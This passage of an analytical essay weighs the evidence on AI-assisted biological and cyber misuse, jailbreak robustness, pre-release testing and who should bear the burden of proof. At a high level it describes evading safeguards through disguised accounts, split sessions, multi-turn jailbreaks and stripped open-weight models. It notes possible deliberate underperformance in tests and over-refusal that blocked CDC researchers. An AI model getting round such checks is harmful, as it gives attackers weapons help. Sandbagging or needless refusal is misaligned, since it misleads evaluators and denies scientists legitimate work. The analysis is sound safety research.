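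Much of the suspicion rests on the users' efforts to hide. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it can also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder much the same. Anyone in a barred country has to disguise their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. Anthropic's figures support this reading. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If ordinary scientists also evade the restrictions, evasion is weak evidence of weapons work. Asking Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in a progress report is a stronger warning sign, because it doesn't help a user get round a regional block. It could still reflect routine confidentiality in a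 government programme.

Even if Weber is right about intent, the cases don't show that Claude brought anyone much closer to a weapon. Anthropic describes Claude's help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical. It interprets the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists persistently seek its models for research with possible military uses, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The users were trained scientists, some with access to specialist laboratories, so their experience reveals little about novices like those in the large uplift trials.

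The cases weaken one argument against caring about refusals. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that failed refusals don't matter for governments, which can train their own models. Yet scientists with state support used resellers and disguised accounts to get access to Claude. A Chinese military researcher who built software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model he ran on his own network. These users evidently saw some advantage in a leading American model, even if it was only convenience.

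### Why a mild record may not mean low hazard

Nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with the help of AI. That doesn't show that the models offer attackers little help, because harm also depends on how many people try and how often safeguards stop them.

Safeguards may be one reason the record shows little harm. In the bird flu case, Anthropic believes that its classifiers pushed the researcher onto models too weak to do expert-level biology, which kept the uplift small. If so, the mild outcome is evidence that the safeguards worked and shouldn't be cited as a reason to do without them. The same problem affects the absence of hacking cases involving Fable and Mythos. Mythos has extra protections against harmful hacking, and Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public, so the lack of cases can't show that these models would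 be harmless in an attacker's hands. The models' limited ability probably also explains part of the record, since Anthropic still judges that its 2025 models were well short of giving a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology.

Providers also don't see everything. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only the use of Claude. Some Claude customers have arrangements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one to hide its content. An attacker with a stolen access key looks to the provider like the key's rightful owner. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company has logs to examine. Some users also split a project into sessions that look harmless separately, as the rocket builders in Yemen did.

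The public record also depends on what companies choose to publish. On one day in September 2026, the number of biological cases that AI companies had disclosed on their own platforms rose from none to five, although some of the activity was at least four months old. The earlier count of zero was therefore partly due to a lack of disclosure.

Selective publication can also make misuse look worse than it is. Anthropic picked striking cases and gave no figure for total use, so readers can't calculate a rate of misuse. It has an interest in appearing vigilant, and its case studies support the vetted-access schemes it recommends. Outsiders can check some of the hacking claims against other evidence, such as Microsoft's July 2026 description of one of the Russian operation's methods. They can't check the biological cases this way, because Anthropic withheld the details that would identify them.

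### What three quiet years can rule out

Even if observers were certain to notice every AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties, seeing none in three years would still be consistent with a surprisingly high rate of such attacks.

If such attacks happen independently at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a completely quiet period would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, and therefore:

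**upper limit on the yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ years observed**

By the statistical rule of three, three years without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one a year. Ten years without an attack would lower the limit to 0.3 a year, or roughly one attack every three years. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take 300 attack-free years.

The limit is the highest rate consistent with the record, not an estimate of the true rate. Much lower rates fit the record better.

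| True average rate | Chance of no attack in three years |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 0.2% |
| One a year | 5% |
| One every 10 years | 74% |
| One every 100 years | 97% |

An attack that killed a million people once a century would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year, so it would matter even though most kinds of harm that rare could be ignored. Because nearly all the deaths would come in a single year, such a risk can be serious for decades without appearing in the record.

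An absence of recorded attacks is even less informative about uplift, because biological attacks were rare before AI. In an invented example, mass-casualty attacks happen on average once every 50 years without AI, and AI triples that rate. The chance of three years without an attack is 94% without AI and 84% with it, so three such years would be little evidence about whether AI had tripled the danger.

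The calculation also relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the rate is constant and that nobody overlooks an attack. Models improve quickly, so the three years without an attack mostly reflect models that developers have since replaced. If only the past year's models are relevant, the observation period is one year and the upper limit rises to three attacks a year. Preparing an attack may also take many months, so any effect of the newest models might not have appeared yet. If observers would recognise only half of all attacks, the limit doubles. They could miss an attack that used a virus already in circulation. Anthropic notes, for example, that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

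### What the quiet does count against

Critics of pre-release checks can fairly reply that a long record without attacks is still evidence. Someone who predicted in 2023 that chatbots would soon cause frequent biological attacks was wrong. Suppose a person initially thought that a rate of one attack a year and a rate of one a century were equally likely. After three years with no attack, they should put the chance of the higher rate at about 5%.

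The reply is much weaker against claims about rarer attacks. If the same person had thought rates of one attack a decade and one a century equally likely, three years without an attack would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%. The record is therefore good evidence against imminent and frequent catastrophe, but it provides almost no evidence about the rare catastrophe that worries most advocates of pre-release checks.

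Surveys of experts don't fill the gap, because they collect opinions rather than observed cases of misuse. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. The published figure combines those who think AI already increases the risk with those who expect it to later.

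Hacking provides a more useful record because attacks are common, victims often notice them, and results arrive within hours or days, so investigators can watch a trend develop. The mild findings of February 2024 appear to have been accurate at the time, but by August 2025 they no longer described what attackers were doing. Even with plenty of data, a mild record was a poor guide to the models of 18 months later.

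In biology, investigators could learn sooner by counting attempts than by waiting for attacks. Several companies would have to publish their counts in a common form, along with the total amount of biological work on their platforms. They would also need a rule for deciding what qualifies as an attempt; neither Anthropic nor Koblentz could say whether there had been an attempt in the five cases of 2026.

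## When a bypassed safeguard does matter

Regulators can't wait for years of misuse data before deciding whether a developer may release a model. They need tests that work before release, and those tests must measure the model's hazard separately from how easily it can be jailbroken.

### Four combinations

In this table, a model has low hazard if it would give an attacker little beyond the baseline even with its safeguards gone.

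| | Safeguards hard to bypass | Safeguards easy to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| **Low hazard** | Release it; the safeguards prevent little serious harm and may turn away legitimate users | Release it; jailbreaks may embarrass the developer, who can fix them later |
| **High hazard** | Release it with its safeguards, monitor use, protect the parameters from theft and keep testing | Hold it back until the safeguards improve, the developer removes the dangerous ability, or only vetted users can get access |

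For a low-hazard model, the decision is the same whether or not the model can be jailbroken, as the objection predicts. The decision for a high-hazard model depends on whether it can be jailbroken. Critics who argue that a bypass matters only when the model adds danger therefore have no grounds for dismissing one in a high-hazard model. In the earlier formula, added harm is proportional to the chance of a bypass whenever the model provides any uplift. If a new model provides ten times its predecessor's uplift, its safeguards must let through a tenth as many attackers to keep the added harm the same.

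A model can belong in different rows for different subjects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold, one level down, for biology and chemistry. A jailbreak that only gets the model to write insulting poems provides no evidence about either danger.

Strong safeguards can also block acceptable requests, which is hard to justify for a low-hazard model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the models that refused hazardous biology questions most often also answered fewer acceptable ones. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous topics, so SecureBio thinks a clearer boundary could reduce the problem. Such errors can still affect public health work. In 2026, Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers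 for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### What a success rate leaves out

Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that incident alongside a much more widely quoted result. In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Their success rates reached 88%. Cisco sells security products, including some for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in safeguards are weak. But its finding that every model failed at least sometimes is consistent with years of government testing.

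The 88% figure is the highest of several results, so it doesn't describe a typical model. More importantly, a success rate measures how often a model gave an answer it should have withheld, not whether the answer was correct, whether a search engine would have provided the same information, or whether someone without training could have used it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that a model's compliance in its own jailbreak results may not indicate risk.

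A success rate is also a poor measure of how much work the attacker had to do. AISI measured a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first, while experts spent more than seven hours developing a new one for the second. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well on their respective models, so success rates alone would have made the two sets of safeguards look much the same.

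Seven hours is a small obstacle for someone with the necessary skill who is planning months of laboratory work, but a much larger one for someone acting on impulse. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. Safeguards of this strength therefore reduce the number of people who get through, but can't be relied on to stop a capable and patient group.

The value of a jailbreak also depends on how many requests it works for. Suppose a project requires answers to 20 forbidden questions, and finding a jailbreak takes seven hours. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak spends seven hours in total, while one who needs a separate jailbreak for each question spends 140. Some attackers won't need a jailbreak at all, because AISI found that models answered certain malicious requests directly.

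Accuracy matters for a similar reason. If an attacker needs 20 correct answers and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 will be right 82% of the time. At 95% per answer, that drops to 36%. A jailbreak that made a model slightly less reliable could therefore leave the attacker with a plan that fails. However, AISI found that the answers its universal jailbreaks extracted were almost as accurate as those a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have given.

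Finally, the company may notice. Gray Swan's figure of 6.2% for one attempt on Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards looks low, but a person who could keep trying would have about an even chance of success after 11 attempts and a 90% chance after 36, assuming that the attempts are independent. Now suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a permanent ban. The chance of getting through before a ban is:

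**0.062 ÷ (0.062 + 0.938 × 0.1) ≈ 40%**

If the risk of a ban is 50%, the chance falls to about 12%. These calculations assume that a banned user stays away, but the operator of the chikungunya research platform returned within days.

Companies can also respond to suspicious behaviour without closing an account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A jailbreak that works on a tester's new account may therefore fail on a flagged one.

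### How robustness has changed

AISI's comparison of ten minutes with seven hours is good evidence that at least one company's biological safeguards became much harder to bypass. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison does not show that safeguards have improved everywhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and AISI's testers usually found safeguards easier to bypass outside biology, even on the same model.

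More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more advanced model will be safer.

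*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows a similar spread in the following summer's models. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than an estimated $14,000.

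Estimates of the cost and effort of a jailbreak can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated attacks could generate universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If other attackers can also automate the work, the hours an expert needs will overstate how hard these systems are to jailbreak.

Companies can also change a model's safeguards at any time after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers between early October and early November 2026. Most results barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of acceptable biology questions to about 57%. That change probably made the model more useful to scientists, but it also shows that a test at launch may not describe the product people use a month later.

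### One model with different safeguards

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is the clearest public example of measuring hazard and safeguards separately. Before the model's release on 17 November, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. The "railfree" version had no biological safeguards. Another kept the model's trained refusals but had no biological classifiers. Three more had the full protections of the public product.

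SecureBio estimated hazard by comparing the model's performance with that of human experts and earlier models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the version without classifiers scored about 61%, while experts averaged 21.6%. The model's score excludes questions it refused. The railfree version could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, sometimes exceeding the published performance.

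Another benchmark tested whether an AI agent could evade DNA synthesis screening, the checks companies use to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Overall, SecureBio saw mixed changes from earlier models and no sudden jump in biological ability.

The trained refusals had changed far more. SecureBio recorded how often each version refused the requests in the screening test:

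| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Trained refusals only, first version | 2.1% |
| Trained refusals only, updated version | 100% |
| Full public safeguards | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused. It sometimes replaced a dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that the advice might still apply to the dangerous sequence.

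Testing only the public product would not have revealed this weakness, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout the assessment. A test of hazard alone would also have missed it, because the model's abilities had hardly changed. The weakness mattered because attackers might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the next defence would be the model's own refusals, which were almost absent.

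SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the release. According to Mowshowitz, the company also adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests after finding in its own tests that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened.

This is good evidence that checking a model before release can find and fix a real fault. Like other benchmark results, though, it is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is in practice. The high score for evading DNA screening, for instance, may overstate the threat. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier model's approach, which defeated certain screening systems but would have been inconvenient for an attacker to use.

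A model that refuses every request in a fixed test may still comply with someone who keeps trying new approaches. The 100% result shows that OpenAI repaired the fault SecureBio had found, but not that the repaired refusals would withstand a determined attack. To establish that, testers need to measure effort, breadth and accuracy, as AISI does.

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards because refusals can hide its abilities, as they may have done in RAND's 2024 exercise. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the outer filter but not the model's own refusals, and those refusals limited what SecureBio could learn about its abilities. The problem is greater for outside testers who can use only the public product, because they have no way to remove the safeguards unless the developer cooperates.

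Government testers use the same approach for hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models found an attack path and completed it. AISI says these results do not represent the models' performance in public use. The results show what a jailbreak could expose, but a separate test is needed to measure how hard a jailbreak would be to find.

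### When anyone can remove the safeguards

For an open-weight model, the two columns of the earlier table become one. Anyone with a copy can remove its refusals and, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, disable any separate monitoring. In the formula, the chance of a bypass is close to 1 for anyone able to run the model without its safeguards, so the decision to publish it should depend on hazard alone.

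Reports of jailbroken open models are easy to misread. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, a September BBC report (Vallance, 2026), describes tests of two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The security company Mindgard said it had persuaded the models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Moonshot began an internal review and said it welcomed outside testing.

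Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the models would discuss any topic after the jailbreak, which suggests that it worked on many kinds of request. This is evidence of weak safeguards but, like Cisco's figure, it does not show whether the answers were correct or useful. Stronger refusals could protect people who use the models through Moonshot's own service but would do little to restrain someone with a downloaded copy.

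A claim about hacking has a similar gap. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Yaron Singer, head of the company Frontier Security, as saying that the lack of safeguards in a publicly available Kimi model makes it "a very good hacking model". But how useful a model is for hacking also depends on how capable it is. In a joint assessment in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

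An open model that lags behind closed models can still be harmful. AISI found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model is dangerous when it is released, an open model may offer similar abilities within a year, without safeguards that anyone can enforce.

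Developers of open-weight models can still reduce the hazard itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot weakened the offensive hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it planned to publish. This is more promising than adding refusals, because someone who removes the refusals from a weakened model gets only the abilities it still has. Whether it works depends on how much skill the company removed and how easily others can restore it.

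In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering reduced dangerous abilities and left useful ones largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the dangerous ones. An assessor should therefore test an open-weight model both in the form its developer plans to publish and after a serious attempt to restore the missing abilities.

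The spread of open models also limits how long the safeguards on closed ones can protect the public. The UK AI Security Institute says that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Judging by the current gap between open and closed models, this period may last only four to seven months for hacking. Software companies can use the same models during that time to find and fix flaws in their products. Biological defences such as new vaccines and better DNA screening may take longer to prepare.

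## Who must prove what before a release

The best reply to the objection is that nobody can know whether a bypass matters without testing the model to measure its hazard. Even if every past model had added nothing to what a search engine offers, critics who used that finding to exempt the next model from testing would be making a forecast, just as Anderljung and colleagues were when they wrote about what frontier models *could* do. In hacking, the mild findings of early 2024 were out of date within 18 months.

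The reply should apply only when there is some sign that the hazard is possible, because nobody has tested most software for biological hazard and there is no reason to start. For a new AI model, that sign might be a large increase in training computation, a predecessor that came close to a danger threshold, or a high score on a test of relevant knowledge. None of these applies to the elementary-school chatbot.

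### Assessing a model and restricting it

Restricting a model requires evidence that it is hazardous, while assessing it requires only a real chance that it is. People on both sides of the debate confuse these standards. The MIT class exercise had no comparison group, so it was poor evidence that the chatbots of 2023 were dangerous, but Soice and colleagues were recommending evaluation, which takes less evidence to justify. 1a3orn's two tests are whether a model adds information and whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. It is fair to expect someone who wants to ban a model to show both, but someone who only wants to evaluate it can't do so in advance, because the evaluation is how they would find out. Supporters of regulation make the opposite mistake when they treat a possible danger as sufficient grounds for a ban.

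An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose that releasing a hazardous model would cost society $1 billion on average, that holding back a harmless one would cost $50 million in lost benefits and, for simplicity, that holding back a hazardous one would cost nothing. A test costs $1 million, catches 80% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The developer holds back any model the test flags. The table shows the expected cost of each policy in millions of dollars, with the lowest in bold.

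| Chance that the model is hazardous | Release untested | Test, then decide | Hold back untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **2** | 6.4 | 49.9 |
| 2% | 20 | **9.9** | 49 |
| 30% | 300 | 64.5 | **35** |

If the chance of hazard is 2%, a critic would be right to reject a ban, because its expected loss is more than twice that of releasing the model untested. But testing the model first halves the expected loss of release. With these numbers, testing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of hazard is between about 0.75% and 18%. Above that range, the test misses too many hazardous models for a pass to be reassuring, so release should wait for a better test.

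A jailbreak can justify testing a model that would otherwise not be worth testing. The $1 billion figure in the example assumes that every attacker gets past the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers, the expected harm would fall to $100 million, and testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of hazard exceeded about 7%. If a jailbreak then showed that the safeguards were easy to bypass, the threshold would return to 0.75%.

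An assessment still restricts a model while it is under way. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, and OpenAI used part of that time to fix the fault SecureBio had found. An assessor with no time limit could restrict a model indefinitely, and no one would have to produce evidence of hazard. A gate therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the results are unclear by then, because that rule determines who bears the burden of proof.

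### When the developer must show inability

One rule requires the developer to show that its model lacks the dangerous capability. The usual format is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, a safety case covers a system from early development to decommissioning.

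In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a safety case for hacking risk. They used an inability argument, in which the developer shows that the model could not do serious damage even without safeguards. They chose this kind of argument because it is the simplest and best understood. The developer starts from the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack and breaks it into claims narrow enough for tests to support.

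| Step | What the developer argues | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threats | The model can't help with even the easiest harmful uses, such as a technical non-expert attacking critical infrastructure, so harder ones are unlikely too | Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may overlook them |
| Choose the tasks | Exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws are a good guide to real attacks | The developer may pick tasks that its model does badly; separate scores may not show what combined skills can do |
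| Set the pass mark | A non-expert using the model still performs worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity | The developer needs to know how each would do with internet search alone, and volunteers may not behave like attackers |
| Run the tests | The model stayed below the mark although testers tried hard to bring out its abilities | Attackers may have better tools or data; a future model might underperform on purpose |

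The third step already includes the objection's premise, because the developer has to compare the model with what people can do using a search engine. The developer can therefore make an inability argument for a model that knows a great deal about hacking, as long as that knowledge doesn't raise a novice to the next level of skill.

The template covers only known types of attack, because no one can write a test for a type that nobody has imagined. The developer instead promises to watch for new types after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm may occur faster than anyone can respond and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Taking an open-weight model offline would do little, so its developer has to foresee more before release.

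They also admit that the template treats each claim as true or false, when a developer would hold it with some degree of confidence. They call dealing with incomplete analysis perhaps the core challenge for such arguments, since nobody can be sure of having listed every threat. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument for catastrophic risks in general, but only as an illustration, and does not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

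Jailbreaks directly undermine what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, in which the developer says that safeguards keep the model from causing harm. They have no bearing on an inability argument, which already assumes that the safeguards are gone. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments. OpenAI can no longer make one about hacking for its Astra models, which it judges to meet the Critical threshold, so its case for releasing them has to rest on a control argument.

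### When the regulator must show marginal risk

The opposite rule allows a developer to release its model unless a regulator shows that the model would let attackers do more harm than they already can. This spares developers from having to prove a negative. It also suits the many products that give no serious reason to suspect a hazard.

For frontier models, though, requiring a regulator to show marginal risk before it can demand a test can be circular, because the regulator will often need the test results to show that risk. Only the developer can supply a version of the model without safeguards, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, and it has a strong reason to refuse if it expects the results to count against it.

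The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Active Site's laboratory trial. The 95% interval for novices' success with models ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the rate without them. If developers had to rule out a doubling of success, they could not release the models, because the interval extends above 2. If a regulator instead had to show, with the same confidence, that the models helped at all, it could not block them, because the interval extends below 1.

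The standard of proof also matters. Hong and colleagues put the chance of at least some uplift at about 86%. That would be enough for a regulator to prove some uplift under the standard used in most civil lawsuits, which is "more likely than not". The regulator would still have to show that the uplift was large enough to matter outside the laboratory.

Larger trials would help, but neither developers nor regulators could easily run one large enough. In the internet-only group, 6.6% of novices completed all three central tasks. If a model made no difference, a developer would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. Ruling out an increase of one-tenth would take about 24,000 in each group. A regulator trying to show a real doubling would need roughly 330 in each group, and Active Site's trial had fewer than 80. A strict burden of proof would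 therefore usually decide the outcome in advance, against whichever side had to meet it.

A more workable arrangement gives each task to whoever can get the evidence. The developer has the unrestricted model, so it should have to provide access and show how hazardous the model's capabilities are. It shouldn't choose the tests alone, because it would be tempted to pick tasks its model does badly. Comparing the model with rival models is harder for a developer, because it can't examine the unrestricted versions of those models. A public body with access to several companies' models could make that comparison, and would be responsible for showing how much the new model adds to the existing hazard.

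### The cost of each error

A wrong decision to release a model can lead to deaths and may also damage the industry, and nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major terrorist attack using AI would make unpredictable, heavy-handed regulation more likely, including compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models. This is a political forecast, but it gives companies a selfish reason to accept modest checks now instead of risking severe ones after an attack.

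Wrongly restricting a model does less visible damage. Someone who misses out on a treatment because scientists got a useful model a year late has also suffered an irreversible loss, though no one is likely to trace it to the delay. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Markus Anderljung of the 2023 white paper co-wrote, notes that controls on which AI systems people develop and how they spread impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It adds that such controls become less practical as more developers can build advanced models, and recommends adding measures that reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

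Even a short delay matters when models go out of date quickly. If a model will be the developer's best for only six months, a three-week check uses up about 12% of that time. The developer can get the same information with much less delay by letting outsiders test near-final versions while it prepares the launch.

The fixed cost of an assessment favours large companies. A $1 million assessment adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run but 20% to that of a $5 million one. Established developers also have biosecurity staff and results from earlier models, which make it easier to argue that a new model is unable to cause serious harm. Exempting models with no plausible hazard would remove much of this burden, and public funding for the tests could reduce the rest.

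A rule based on marginal risk can favor later entrants over incumbents. The first company to reach a dangerous capability would face the strictest scrutiny, while later ones could argue that attackers already had access to it. Whether a pre-release check protects incumbents depends partly on what the regulator compares a new model with, and on how much the paperwork costs.

False alarms also use up attention. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that frightening stories about technology helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. He thinks officials are repeating the mistake with AI, for example in a House Intelligence Committee report of August 2026 that warned of "Black Swan" AI risks. His argument applies more to government-wide alarm than to a few weeks of specialist testing, which takes little away from counterterrorism.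 But it is a fair warning about which hazards testers choose. The Breaking Defense article calls for AI companies to treat conventional attacks as similar in importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A pre-release check limited to pandemic risks could miss a model that made bombings easier.

### What developers decided in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a capability threshold, or that Anthropic had not yet determined was far enough below one. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific or technical education who were trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

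Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that in such cases "we want to bias towards caution". He was concerned that the model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could.

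Failing to prove inability had mild consequences. Anthropic released the model anyway, with extra classifiers to screen for help with weapons, rewards for people who found jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. The new safeguards were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that could extract long chains of help beyond what was possible without language models, not to keep someone from getting a single, commonly available fact. The company accepted that the safeguards might occasionally block legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company began preparing them before it knew that any model needed them.

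OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. ChatGPT agent was a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

Such precautions can make sense on weak evidence because they cost much less than blocking a release. In the invented example, suppose stronger safeguards cost $5 million in refused legitimate requests and prevent 80% of the harm from a hazardous model. They are worth having if the chance that the model is hazardous is above about 0.6%. When no test is available, holding the model back is worthwhile only if that chance is above 4.8%. Being unable to rule out a hazard may therefore justify a targeted filter even when it is a poor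 reason for a ban.

### The view from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluations had "clearly" shown its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. A reader could take this as an admission that the alarm of May 2025 was false.

The 2025 decision was about whether a novice could get help to make a known kind of weapon, while the 2026 statement is about whether a trained scientist could get help with dangerous research. A model that explains standard techniques may be valuable to the novice but useless to the scientist, who already knows them. So Anthropic could be unsure about the first threshold and confident about the second without contradicting itself.

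The later statement also doesn't show that the precaution against novices was necessary. Opus 4 was among the models available in Active Site's trial, which was inconclusive. The best public evidence on novices therefore leaves the question about as unsettled as it was when Anthropic made its decision in May 2025. The decision was reasonable given what the company knew, though the risk it guarded against may have been very small.

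Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about sophisticated users. The evidence on its current models is uncertain, so it launched recent ones, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research with both beneficial and harmful uses. The reasoning resembles that of 2025, but these safeguards burden legitimate research more, because the people most likely to run into them are working scientists. A filter that covers advanced research will block many more legitimate projects than one against novices making known weapons, which blocks few. It therefore needs stronger evidence of hazard, or a reliable way to give vetted scientists access.

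In both years, the company itself set the threshold, ran many of the tests and decided what to do about an unclear result. A more sceptical developer with the same evidence could have released its model without the extra protections. The 2025 decisions show that companies can voluntarily take precautions when the evidence is uncertain, but not what a company would do if caution threatened an important launch.

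### Evidence before a disaster

A successful attack would settle part of the argument, but only after doing terrible harm. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and other researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which starts from the premise that such an attack has happened and works backwards to its causes. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also offers two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

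Falsifiable predictions are better than vague warnings because readers will be able to tell if the researchers were wrong. But a prediction about *how* the first attack happens can't be fully checked until there has been one. If the attack comes by an unexpected route, the predictions could all fail even though the danger was real. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports the project's warning that companies must act now. They would therefore have to act before the predictions can be fully checked.

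To settle anything earlier, forecasters would have to predict dated events that come before an attack, such as the result of the next large laboratory trial or the number of attempts at biological misuse that several companies will report in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who estimated how likely harmful AI events are and when a major government will restrict a model's release. Over time, comparing such forecasts with what happens shows whose judgement deserves trust. However, a government restriction would be weak evidence of hazard, because governments can restrict harmless models by mistake.

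*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If this is right, investigators should see many small improvements in what terrorist groups already do, but no sudden increase in the severity of attacks.

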